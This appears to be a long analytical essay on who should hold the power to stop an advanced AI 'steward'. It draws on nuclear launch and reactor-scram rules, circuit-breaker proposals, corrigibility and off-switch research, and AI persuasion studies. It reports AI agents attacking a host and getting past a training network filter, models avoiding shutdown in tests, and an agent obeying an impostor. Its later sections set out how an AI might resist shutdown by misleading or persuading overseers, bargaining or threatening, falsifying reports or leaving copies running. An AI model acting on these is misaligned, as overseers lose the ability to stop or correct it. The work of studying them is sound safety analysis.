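According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, a large group of its AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and then moved to contain them. OpenAI had the technical means to stop the agents during the attack, but it discovered their involvement too late.

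OpenAI afterwards paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent got around a network filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards,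 so the company itself would judge whether it had met that condition. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses show that a company can stop its own work to its own disadvantage, but not that it would do so if a rival were about to overtake it. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause its scaling or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a revised policy had dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can change a rule it set for itself, much as Strategic Air Command could set its own launch codes to zeros.

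On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor or committee could object to a company's plans, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating the main AI companies, can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, but the process is slow and Congress did not design it to halt a training run.

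Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had a more specific power: it can enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

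| Decision | Who decides | Who can object | Who outside can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training at OpenAI or Anthropic | The company | Its directors, staff and investors | No US agency has a power designed for this |
| Following the White House accord | Each company that signed | Its auditor and board committee | Nobody |
| Withdrawing a model from the EU market | The company, or the Commission if the company does not act | The company, in talks with the Commission or in court | The Commission, through fines |

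The Commission's powers mostly cover models already on the market, and the AI Act largely exempts earlier research and testing. The July attack came from agents in a test, and the September pause began with a training run. Even for a model on sale in Europe, the Commission has legal authority but does not hold the weights or control the computers. If a company ignored its decision, the Commission could fine the company but could not switch the model off.

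## Do launch rules suit the power to stop an AI?

If a public body had a switch that could stop a superintelligent steward, which the European Commission does not have today, it would still have to decide how many people must agree to use it. Nuclear forces usually require at least two people to release a weapon. This suits a weapon, which does nothing until someone releases it, because requiring more people makes the dangerous act harder. The same requirement would make a steward harder to stop, since it would run until someone intervened.

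The difference between launching a missile and stopping an AI steward matters most when nobody acts. If the key holders are asleep, dead, out of reach or still arguing, a missile stays in its silo, while a steward carries on with whatever it was doing. By default, then, a missile does what people want on almost every day of its existence, but a steward that has gone wrong keeps doing what people need to stop.

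### Three key holders

Suppose three officials each have a key that can stop the steward. When the steward is working properly, each official has a 1% chance of wrongly wanting to stop it. When it has gone wrong, each has a 10% chance of failing to act, perhaps because they missed the warning or did not believe it. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the officials' mistakes are independent.

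Suppose each of three officials independently has a 1% chance of stopping the steward wrongly and a 10% chance of failing to stop it in an emergency. If any one of them can stop it, the chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and the chance that it keeps running in an emergency is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If all three must agree, the chance of a wrongful stop falls to 0.01³, or one in a million. But one official's failure to act is then enough to block a necessary stop, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

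| Rule | Wrongful stop | Missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three can stop the steward | about 3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | about 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 27% |
| Two of four must agree | about 0.06% | about 0.4% |

Unanimity looks excellent for a launch, where acting wrongly is the catastrophe. For a stop, it would leave the steward running in more than a quarter of real emergencies. Adding a fourth official while still requiring only two avoids part of the trade-off, since missed stops fall sharply and wrongful ones only double. Reactor designers often do something similar, fitting four sensor channels and letting any two shut the reactor down. If the officials tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all relied on one source of information about the steward, the choice of rule would matter less, because every rule's error rates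 would move towards those of a single official, 1% for wrongful stops and 10% for missed ones.

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as how often it happens. Suppose one occasion in 100 is a real emergency. Over 100 occasions, letting one official stop the steward instead of requiring two would add about 2.9 wrongful stops and prevent about 0.027 missed ones. The one-key rule is therefore better only if a missed stop would do roughly a hundred times as much harm as a wrongful one. That is easy to believe if the steward could do permanent harm and a stop causes an afternoon's inconvenience, but harder to believe if a stop cuts off a country's hospitals.

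Experience with simpler machines suggests that a 10% chance of failing to act is optimistic. The legal scholar Perez (2026) opens *The Law of Stop* with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

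Trained people also hesitate. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such cases.

He also had two language models classify some 1,400 reports of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. That figure doesn't show how many people should have to agree to a stop, because a database of harms leaves out stops that came in time and probably leaves out needless stops too.

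A stop button that anyone can press has drawbacks. Stopping an escalator suddenly can make riders fall, and Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator stop buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Even if one key holder is enough to stop a steward, its operators need to know that the person giving the order is a key holder.

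### A key that stops and a licence that runs out

A stop key works only if someone uses it. The alternative is a licence that key holders must keep renewing, so the steward stops if they do nothing. Petrie's proposed chips work this way, and Petrie compares them to a deadman's switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go.

A licensed steward would stop if its licensors fell silent, whereas Soviet engineers built Perimeter so that silence from the leadership could lead to a launch. Killing or isolating the key holders would no longer keep a rogue steward running, because its licence would soon lapse. But anyone could stop the steward by cutting a communications link.

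Licences also create a risk that a missed signature will stop the steward by accident. Suppose all three officials must sign a renewal every week, and each independently misses the deadline one week in 1,000. The chance of at least one accidental stop in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14%. If any two signatures are enough, the chance falls to about 1 in 6,400, but an official who thought the steward was dangerous could no longer stop it alone by refusing to sign. A rule requiring every signature, though, would let each official demand concessions in return for signing.

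A refusal takes effect only when the current licence runs out. If licences last for days, as Petrie suggests, a steward could keep running for days after everyone had agreed to stop it, so it would also need a stop key.

The worst case is an unintended lapse of licences in a society that depends on the steward. In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance is zero whenever it powers on. If a steward ran the electricity grid and the grid failed, the steward's chips would need new licences before it could help restore power, and the licensing office would need power and a network to issue them. Petrie proposes preparing emergency routes for the licences, including satellite links and storage devices carried by hand.

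Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that if governments shut down digital infrastructure for days to contain an AI, supply chains could suffer severe shocks, and that shutting down power could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. A lapsed licence would have similar effects if the steward ran those services. Hospitals have generators and food distributors hold some stock, so losing the steward for an hour would do much less harm than losing it for a week. A renewable licence is tolerable only if such reserves last longer than it takes to renew the licence or replace the steward.

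### The reactor scram

Nuclear power offers a closer precedent for stopping an AI than nuclear weapons do. Like an AI steward, a reactor runs continuously, supplies something people depend on, and can become dangerous if nobody stops it in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Scram* defines a reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of the control rods. The rods absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. A scram can happen automatically, or the reactor operator can trigger it by hand without the agreement of the head of the company.

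The NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* require the automatic protection system to sense accident conditions, such as a dangerous rise in pressure, and start the shutdown itself. No single failure may disable it. Its redundant channels must be independent, and designers should build them in different ways where practical, so that a shared cause is less likely to disable them all. The system must still work if the ordinary controls fail. The reactor also needs two independent means of controlling the reaction that use different principles.

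If a reactor's protection system loses power, it must "fail into a safe state" or into another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in if the power fails. These reactors are therefore off by default, as an AI would be under a renewable licence.

A reactor still needs cooling after it is shut down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of the heat produced at full power. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the control rods went in as intended, but a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators took another 16 hours to make the plant safe. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake. A tsunami then disabled the backup power for their cooling, and three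 cores melted.

US regulations treat shutdown as a condition that a nuclear plant must be able to maintain. The NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* counts equipment as safety equipment if a plant needs it to shut down the reactor and keep it safely shut down. It also defines an alternative power source for a plant that has lost its other supplies, which must be unlikely to fail for the same reason they did. The design criteria require two physically independent circuits to bring power from the grid.

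A power cut can shut down a reactor by releasing its control rods, and also stop the pumps that cool it. Similarly, a communications failure could stop a steward with a renewable licence and also cut off the people who must take over its work. The equivalent of cooling would include staff who can run the grid by hand, simpler software for essential services, and food stocks.

Perez explains that cutting the power to a chemical plant at the wrong moment can set off the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of a unit order one. A steward's overseers could likewise let many people raise an alarm but give the power to stop the steward to fewer people, who know which services must hand over their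 work first.

Current AI law has not gone this far. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar way to halt "in a safe state". Perez objects that the Act does not settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what counts as safe. He surveyed forty sets of AI rules and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when a system may run again.

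Reactor regulation does cover restarting. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operating company must shut it down, report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review the cause and get the Commission's permission before restarting. The owners of the Salem, Millstone and Cooper plants shut them down voluntarily in the 1990s but, according to *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* by the nuclear monitoring group EFMR, still needed the regulator's approval to restart. One operator can stop a reactor within seconds, while restarting it after a serious problem may take a long review by an outside body. Launch rules and reactor rules both require extra authorization for the act that releases energy.

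The comparison is weakest on triggers. Engineers can measure a reactor's pressure and know in advance which reading is dangerous, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether an AI steward's goals have gone wrong. An automatic stop would therefore have to respond to visible behaviour.

### Circuit-breakers for AI

Several proposals try to specify such behaviour. Their term, circuit-breaker, comes from electrical engineering and from stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast.

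*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes graded interventions for a market in which many AI agents trade and work with one another. Possible triggers are a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of a resource, or a burst of new tools. The response could start with making transactions more expensive for a few fast agents, or limiting how often they can use a service, and go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Exempting essential activity would protect hospitals from the pause, but the pause would then not stop a fault in the part of the system that serves them.

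In his framework, Gruetzemacher cites the scram as a model and separates accidents from deliberate resistance. When AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, breaking the connection ends the problem, so he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly. An AI working against people would adapt to a brief halt, so for that case he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each authorised at a higher level. These would stay in place until people had confirmed that the threat was gone.

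He thinks officials should take a drastic step only when the harm from the AI is about as large as the harm from the step. He generally rejects automatic triggers for shutting down power supplies because a false alarm could do great damage. His framework does not cover detection, however. In the first hour of an incident, officials might not know whether they were facing an accident or an opponent, and the two call for different responses.

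Gruetzemacher also wants the breaker to disconnect by default if someone compromises it. This is sensible for one data centre but much riskier for a steward that runs a country's power supply. Attackers have already targeted shutdown systems. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers responsible for safe shutdown. Perez reports that they discovered it only because it had shut down the plant by accident.

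*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any member of staff who feared an imminent and extreme risk could trigger an initial halt in training. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior managers, and the technical team would have to convince the project's board that training was safe before it resumed. Staff would need to contact only one person, who would carry out the pause. That keeps the process short, but the project would need a deputy in case that person was asleep or unwilling.

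| Proposal | What starts the halt | How far it can go | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distributional AGI Safety* | Automatic monitoring of agents' activity | From limits on a few agents to a pause of all non-essential activity | People classify the problem and, if necessary, contain it |
| Gruetzemacher, for accidents | Automatic thresholds | From one facility to several countries | A quick reset, with a restricted "safe mode" for checks |
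| Gruetzemacher, for an AI that resists | Officials, at rising levels of authority | Up to shutting down power supplies | Confirmation that the threat is gone |
| *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* | Any member of staff, or a test result beyond a set limit | A halt in training | The board accepts the case that it is safe to resume |

Another option is to protect the services instead of stopping the AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests circuit-breakers on stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that an AI's failure in one place does not spread to others. It also recommends that governments be able to shut down data centres as a last resort, and describes such a shutdown as fairly simple if the AI is confined to those data centres.

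*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes building the trigger into the AI by making its own shutdown its main goal. The AI would do useful work while it was too weak to achieve this, and would switch itself off if it became capable enough to defeat its containment. Conitzer admits that such an AI might first make major changes in the world to ensure its plan succeeded. The proposal could serve as a warning during development, but it doesn't suit a steward, which would need to be very capable from the start and so would have no reason to stay on.

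A halt in June 2026 shows how much easier it is to stop a model than to agree on when to restart it. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government's reason was a method of getting around the safeguards. Anthropic disputed this reason, saying the weakness was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method.

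The order was an export-control measure, and no law designed for stopping AI specified what evidence it required or the conditions for lifting it. A single key holder had stopped the models on contested evidence. The world managed without them for 19 days, but it might not manage that long without a steward.

### Which acts can people undo?

The case for making a steward easy to stop depends on people being able to reverse a mistaken stop, but they may be unable to reverse a decision to dissolve it. If officials deleted every copy of its weights, nobody could restart it, and people might be unable to build another before they needed it. If the steward had been holding off an epidemic or a hostile AI, the loss could be as permanent as the damage from a launch. The key holders would then have good reason to adopt launch-style rules that require several independent people to all consent, with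 checks that each consent is genuine.

The objection holds for dissolution but not for every use of override authority. In the earlier example, with one real emergency in 100 occasions, requiring all three keys is better than requiring two only if using the override wrongly would do more than about eight times as much harm as failing to use it in a real emergency. A mistaken dissolution could easily do that much harm, but a mistaken one-hour pause probably would not.

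Requiring unanimity would still block a justified dissolution 27% of the time. This matters less if officials have already stopped the steward, because they can keep it stopped and vote again. If their errors were independent from one vote to the next, the chance of failing three times would be about 2%. In practice, an official who refused once would probably refuse again, but with the steward safely stopped, the others could spend months gathering evidence, whereas a president facing incoming missiles has minutes to decide.

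That extra time is available only if the stop works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists what people assume when they say they could simply switch an AI off. They must notice the danger in time, trace it to parts of the system they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. If a stopped steward could restart from a hidden copy, or if people could not live without its services, key holders might have to decide quickly whether to dissolve it, in which case a slow unanimous vote would be dangerous. Keeping a sealed copy of the weights would make dissolution less final, but someone could steal or restart the copy, so the steward's role would not have ended for good.

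Correcting a steward falls between stopping it and dissolving it. Engineers who keep the old weights can restore them, but they cannot undo what the steward did under its new goals. A hostile correction is also more like a launch than a stop is, because it could turn the steward's abilities against someone. The number of keys could therefore depend on the kind of change. Withdrawing one of the steward's powers is close to a partial stop and could need only one or two keys. Giving it a new power or rewriting its goals should need more keys, as well as a trial before the changed steward resumes work.

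Even a temporary stop can do permanent harm. Patients may die during an outage, and an attacker might want the steward stopped for just an hour. Limiting how long one official can stop the steward would reduce the damage from a mistake, but the rules must specify what happens when the time runs out. If the steward restarts unless others confirm the stop, a dangerous AI could resume running because they didn't respond. If it stays off until they agree to restart it, one official's mistake could last as long as the others are out of reach.

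US reactors stay off after exceeding a safety limit, which is practical because other power stations can usually supply the grid. The same rule would be practical for an AI steward only if something else could do its work. Gruetzemacher therefore counts emergency food supplies and backup power among the ways to reduce the risk from AI, since leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect people to survive it.

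## What if the AI can resist or influence the key holders?

The calculations about stop keys assumed that the steward does nothing while three officials decide whether to stop it. That holds for a missile, which does not react to its crew's deliberations. A superintelligent steward could learn that a vote was coming and try to change the result or make it irrelevant.

### Reasons to avoid correction

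Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a way to remove the incentive to resist shutdown that almost any goal gives an AI. They called the task the shutdown problem and studied it in a simple model. The AI acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. They wanted the AI's goals to meet five requirements:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
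2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goals.

An obvious approach is to give the AI its normal goal while the button is unpressed and a reward for shutting down once someone presses it, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose a steward expects 100 points from carrying on, and its overseers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. It could mislead them so that the chance falls to 10%, or provoke them so that it rises to 90%. Either way, it would lose 5 points, but only if it carries on. The table shows how many points it would expect from each choice. The numbers are illustrative, but Soares and colleagues proved the general result.

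| Reward for shutting down | Leave the overseers alone | Mislead them | Provoke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

The steward leaves its overseers alone only if shutting down is worth about as much to it as carrying on. That balance is hard to keep, because the value of carrying on changes with events. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had devised a correction that restores it automatically. When someone presses the button, the AI receives the value it expected from carrying on, minus the value it expects from shutting down. It is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed and will not give up anything to influence that.

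However, an indifferent AI may create systems that ignore the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software for automated construction machinery, and making the machinery obey the button would take slightly longer. The AI will skip this step, because the correction compensates it for any harm the machinery does after a shutdown.

The correction can also reward an AI for shutting itself down when it gets bad news. Suppose the AI will gain 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The correction gives the AI what it would have gained with the button unpressed, so it now expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

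An indifferent steward would therefore have no reason to attack or maintain a lock on its own goals, so its overseers would have to check every new system it built, including any meant to help them check.

### When an AI would defer to a person

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give the AI a positive reason to keep its off switch working. They imagined a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off.

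If the person always judges correctly, the robot never loses by asking her first, because she will stop only the plans that would harm her. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of benefiting her by 10 points and a 10% chance of harming her by 50 points. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), while asking first is worth 9, because she would stop the plan in the bad case.

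People make mistakes, though. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 9 − 14e, which is still better than acting at once if e is below about 36%. Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that its plan is good. Acting at once is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.4e, so the robot will ask only if she is wrong less than about 5% of the time. In the first case, but not the second, it would consult a person who is wrong one time in ten.

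In the paper's general version, the robot's estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot waits for the person's decision only if

σ² × R > |μ| × C.

C is the probability that the person will overrule the robot's best guess. R measures how much more likely she is to allow a plan as its true value rises, so it is high for a good judge and zero for someone who decides at random. The robot defers to her when it is uncertain and she judges well, but acts alone when it is confident and expects her to overrule it for poor reasons.

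An AI should sometimes act alone. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and says it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But an AI far more capable than its overseers might conclude that it would be irresponsible to show them one too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person's judgment is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

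A lock that depends on this kind of deference would be weakest when the steward is confident and wrong, which is when people would need it most. Designers could make the steward less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options the robot has. They also assumed that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had another source of that information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

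Soares and colleagues objected that an AI that is unsure what people want may still resist changes to how it finds out. They imagined an AI tasked with maximising people's inner satisfaction. It might carefully investigate which drugs satisfy people most, then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

### Useful AIs and the shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that cover a wider range of AIs. He describes AIs as wanting and preferring things, but only as shorthand for how they act. In plain words, the theorems are:

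1. An AI that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an AI that prefers the opposite will try to get someone to press it.
2. An AI that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An AI that is patient enough to be useful will sometimes give up something now to influence the button later, and a more patient AI will give up more.

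Each theorem depends on conditions. For example, the first assumes that the AI thinks at least one step ahead and does not object to tampering in itself. The second assumes that the AI's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

Thornley illustrates the second theorem with an AI that discovers facts. It might find zero to five facts whether it is shut down early or runs longer, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the AI always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

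The same AI illustrates the third theorem. If it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today, it will also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. A steward of civilisation would have to distinguish finely between outcomes and plan over decades, so it would need to be highly discriminating and highly patient, the traits that the theorems link to tampering.

Engineers could train an AI to dislike tampering, which would violate a condition of the first theorem. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this training. They can punish the methods they think of, such as blocking the button, but the AI might still mislead them, make threats, recruit other AIs or build a decoy button. Nobody can yet look inside an AI and tell whether it has learned to avoid tampering in general or only the methods that were punished. The AI might also tamper despite its aversion if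 it found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

Thornley has instead explored dropping the assumption that an AI's preferences are complete. The AI would have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if one of them were made slightly better, so it would not give anything up to exchange one for the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game between an AI and the person it assists. One of its requirements is that blocking a shutdown is never the AI's best option.

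To be sure that an AI will leave a lock alone, the lock's designer must be sure that the AI violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley did not find a condition that engineers could clearly train a useful AI to violate and whose violation would clearly keep the AI under control.

### How likely is resistance?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this case needs more support than its advocates have given it. An AI may have many goals, including human welfare, and even if survival helps with one, it need not help with all of them together. His objection is strongest where the AI's own actions are about to cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an AI might have.

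*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a well-known mathematical argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. How an AI would behave under most possible goals is weak evidence of how it would behave under goals that engineers have deliberately shaped.

Thorstad also tells a story about his dog, which picks up something unpleasant on a walk and drops it when asked. An AI might likewise prefer to carry on and still stop when told. The story answers the worry that an AI would disobey an order to stop better than the worry that it would keep the order from being given, since a dog that drops food on command may also learn to eat where nobody can see it.

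Evidence from current models is limited. Thorstad reports that some leading models avoided shutdown in tests, and a few did so often, but that clearer instructions greatly reduced this and sometimes eliminated it. The models date from 2025, and he stresses that the main test did not involve serious harm.

He also warns that the proposed remedies make AIs less useful, so developers should know how large the danger is before they accept that loss. His doubts are a good reason not to assume that a steward would resist. Designers of an override still have to plan for a steward that does, just as the designers of coded locks planned for thieves even though most people near a weapon are honest.

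### Persuading and bargaining

A steward that obeyed every shutdown order might still influence whether anyone gave one. The best evidence on AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, without being told which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated the proposal again afterwards. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

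The human persuaders included the best performers in an online persuasion tournament and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Both groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also helped choose the issues and were paid to research them. The table shows results relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
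|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

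The AI's lead over human debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

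In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

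In these experiments, experts competed with the AI to persuade other people, so the results don't directly show how well it could persuade experts. The closest evidence is that the AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about issues in which they had little at stake. Officials with a legal duty and a staff to check claims might be harder to persuade. But a superintelligent steward would presumably be more persuasive than these models, and it could talk to the officials for years.

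Persuasion would also make a missed stop more likely under different voting rules. In the earlier example, each of three officials had a 10% chance of failing to act in an emergency. Suppose the steward's arguments raised that to 30%. If any one official can stop the steward, the chance of a missed stop rises from 0.1% to 2.7%. If all three must agree, it rises from 27% to 66%. These figures assume that the officials fail independently, but the same argument might convince all of them.

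The steward may be right, so overseers should not ban it from arguing. They could limit it to one short written case, which independent staff would check before the officials saw it. This would remove the volume and speed that seem to have given the AI its lead. For a dissolution, a second vote months later would let some of the persuasion wear off, as it did in the experiments. An emergency would leave no time for a second vote, so the stop key should need few people.

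A second AI could argue the opposite case. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides use the best systems, influence may pass to the companies that build those systems and decide what they argue for. The second AI would therefore need to come from a different developer.

Bargaining is harder to regulate. Ukraine gained bargaining power from the warheads on its territory, but an AI steward could bargain for itself. It could offer a key holder money, protection or a medical treatment, or describe what would happen to the hospitals if it stopped operating. That description could be an honest warning or a threat, and the wording can be the same in both cases.

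Governments already respond to bribery and lobbying of officials with disclosure rules, bans on private contact and limited terms of office. These measures would help protect key holders too, but an AI steward could try to influence every key holder at once, as well as their successors. Its bargaining power would come mainly from services that people could not replace, so the reserves that would let people survive stopping it would also weaken its offers and threats.

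### Who supplies the information

Key holders need to know what the steward is doing, and the steward may be their best source of that information. The faulty chip behind the 1980 false alarm could not alter the radar readings to match its error, but a steward that ran every sensor could make all the readings agree with a false account.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the steward has gone wrong. An independent monitor reports "all well" 99% of the time when the steward is working properly and 10% of the time when it has gone wrong. After such a report, officials can lower their estimate of the chance that something is wrong to about 0.1%. If the steward writes the report itself, and always reports that all is well when it has gone wrong, their estimate should stay at about 1%.

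*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to cases in which the AI and the person each know things the other does not. Giving either of them more information can make the AI wait for permission more often or less often, because it changes which joint plan works best. Better instruments for an overseer could therefore lead the AI to consult people less.

Independent meters on the steward's power supply and independent inspectors at the services it runs would still be useful, because they could reveal what it does, though not why. They would also need to work quickly. OpenAI took about a week to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, which were far less capable than a steward would be.

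### Many copies

An AI may run as thousands of copies, and it may build other systems that carry on its work. Carey and Everitt's model of the shutdown problem separates the AI's decision to obey from whether it and all the agents it has created have in fact shut down. An AI could sincerely obey a shutdown order and still leave behind an agent that never received it.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of an AI steward and each has a 99.9% chance of stopping when told. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one keeps running is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That one copy might be enough to restore the rest, whereas a nuclear attack is hardly affected if one missile in a thousand fails to launch.

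Copies of one model share the same weights, so they are unlikely to fail independently. They might all stop, or all refuse for the same reason, which makes them poor checks on one another. Two copies that checked each other's work would formally satisfy a two-person rule, but any flaw in their training would affect both.

Chip locks could limit copying, and an escaped copy would lose most of the steward's power if the grid, the banks and the armed forces stopped accepting its instructions. Cutting off a copy this way works only if people control those connections and can tell the steward's instructions from the copy's. It would not contain a copy that could break into the systems that had disconnected it.

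Officials would also have to define what counts as a shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI that has started constructing a building should halt its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or first take down what it has built, which would keep part of it running for hours or days. An AI with many tasks to finish safely would have a legitimate reason to delay, and an AI that only wanted more time could give the same reason.

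### No crew left to refuse

In several of the nuclear crises, the outcome depended on people refusing to obey. General Thiry ignored the rebels in Algiers, and Soviet commanders disconnected the plotters in Moscow. A leader who wanted to seize power had to persuade many such people, or at least keep them from acting.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems that security tests don't detect and that takes effect only once the systems are in use. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until it was strong enough to take over.

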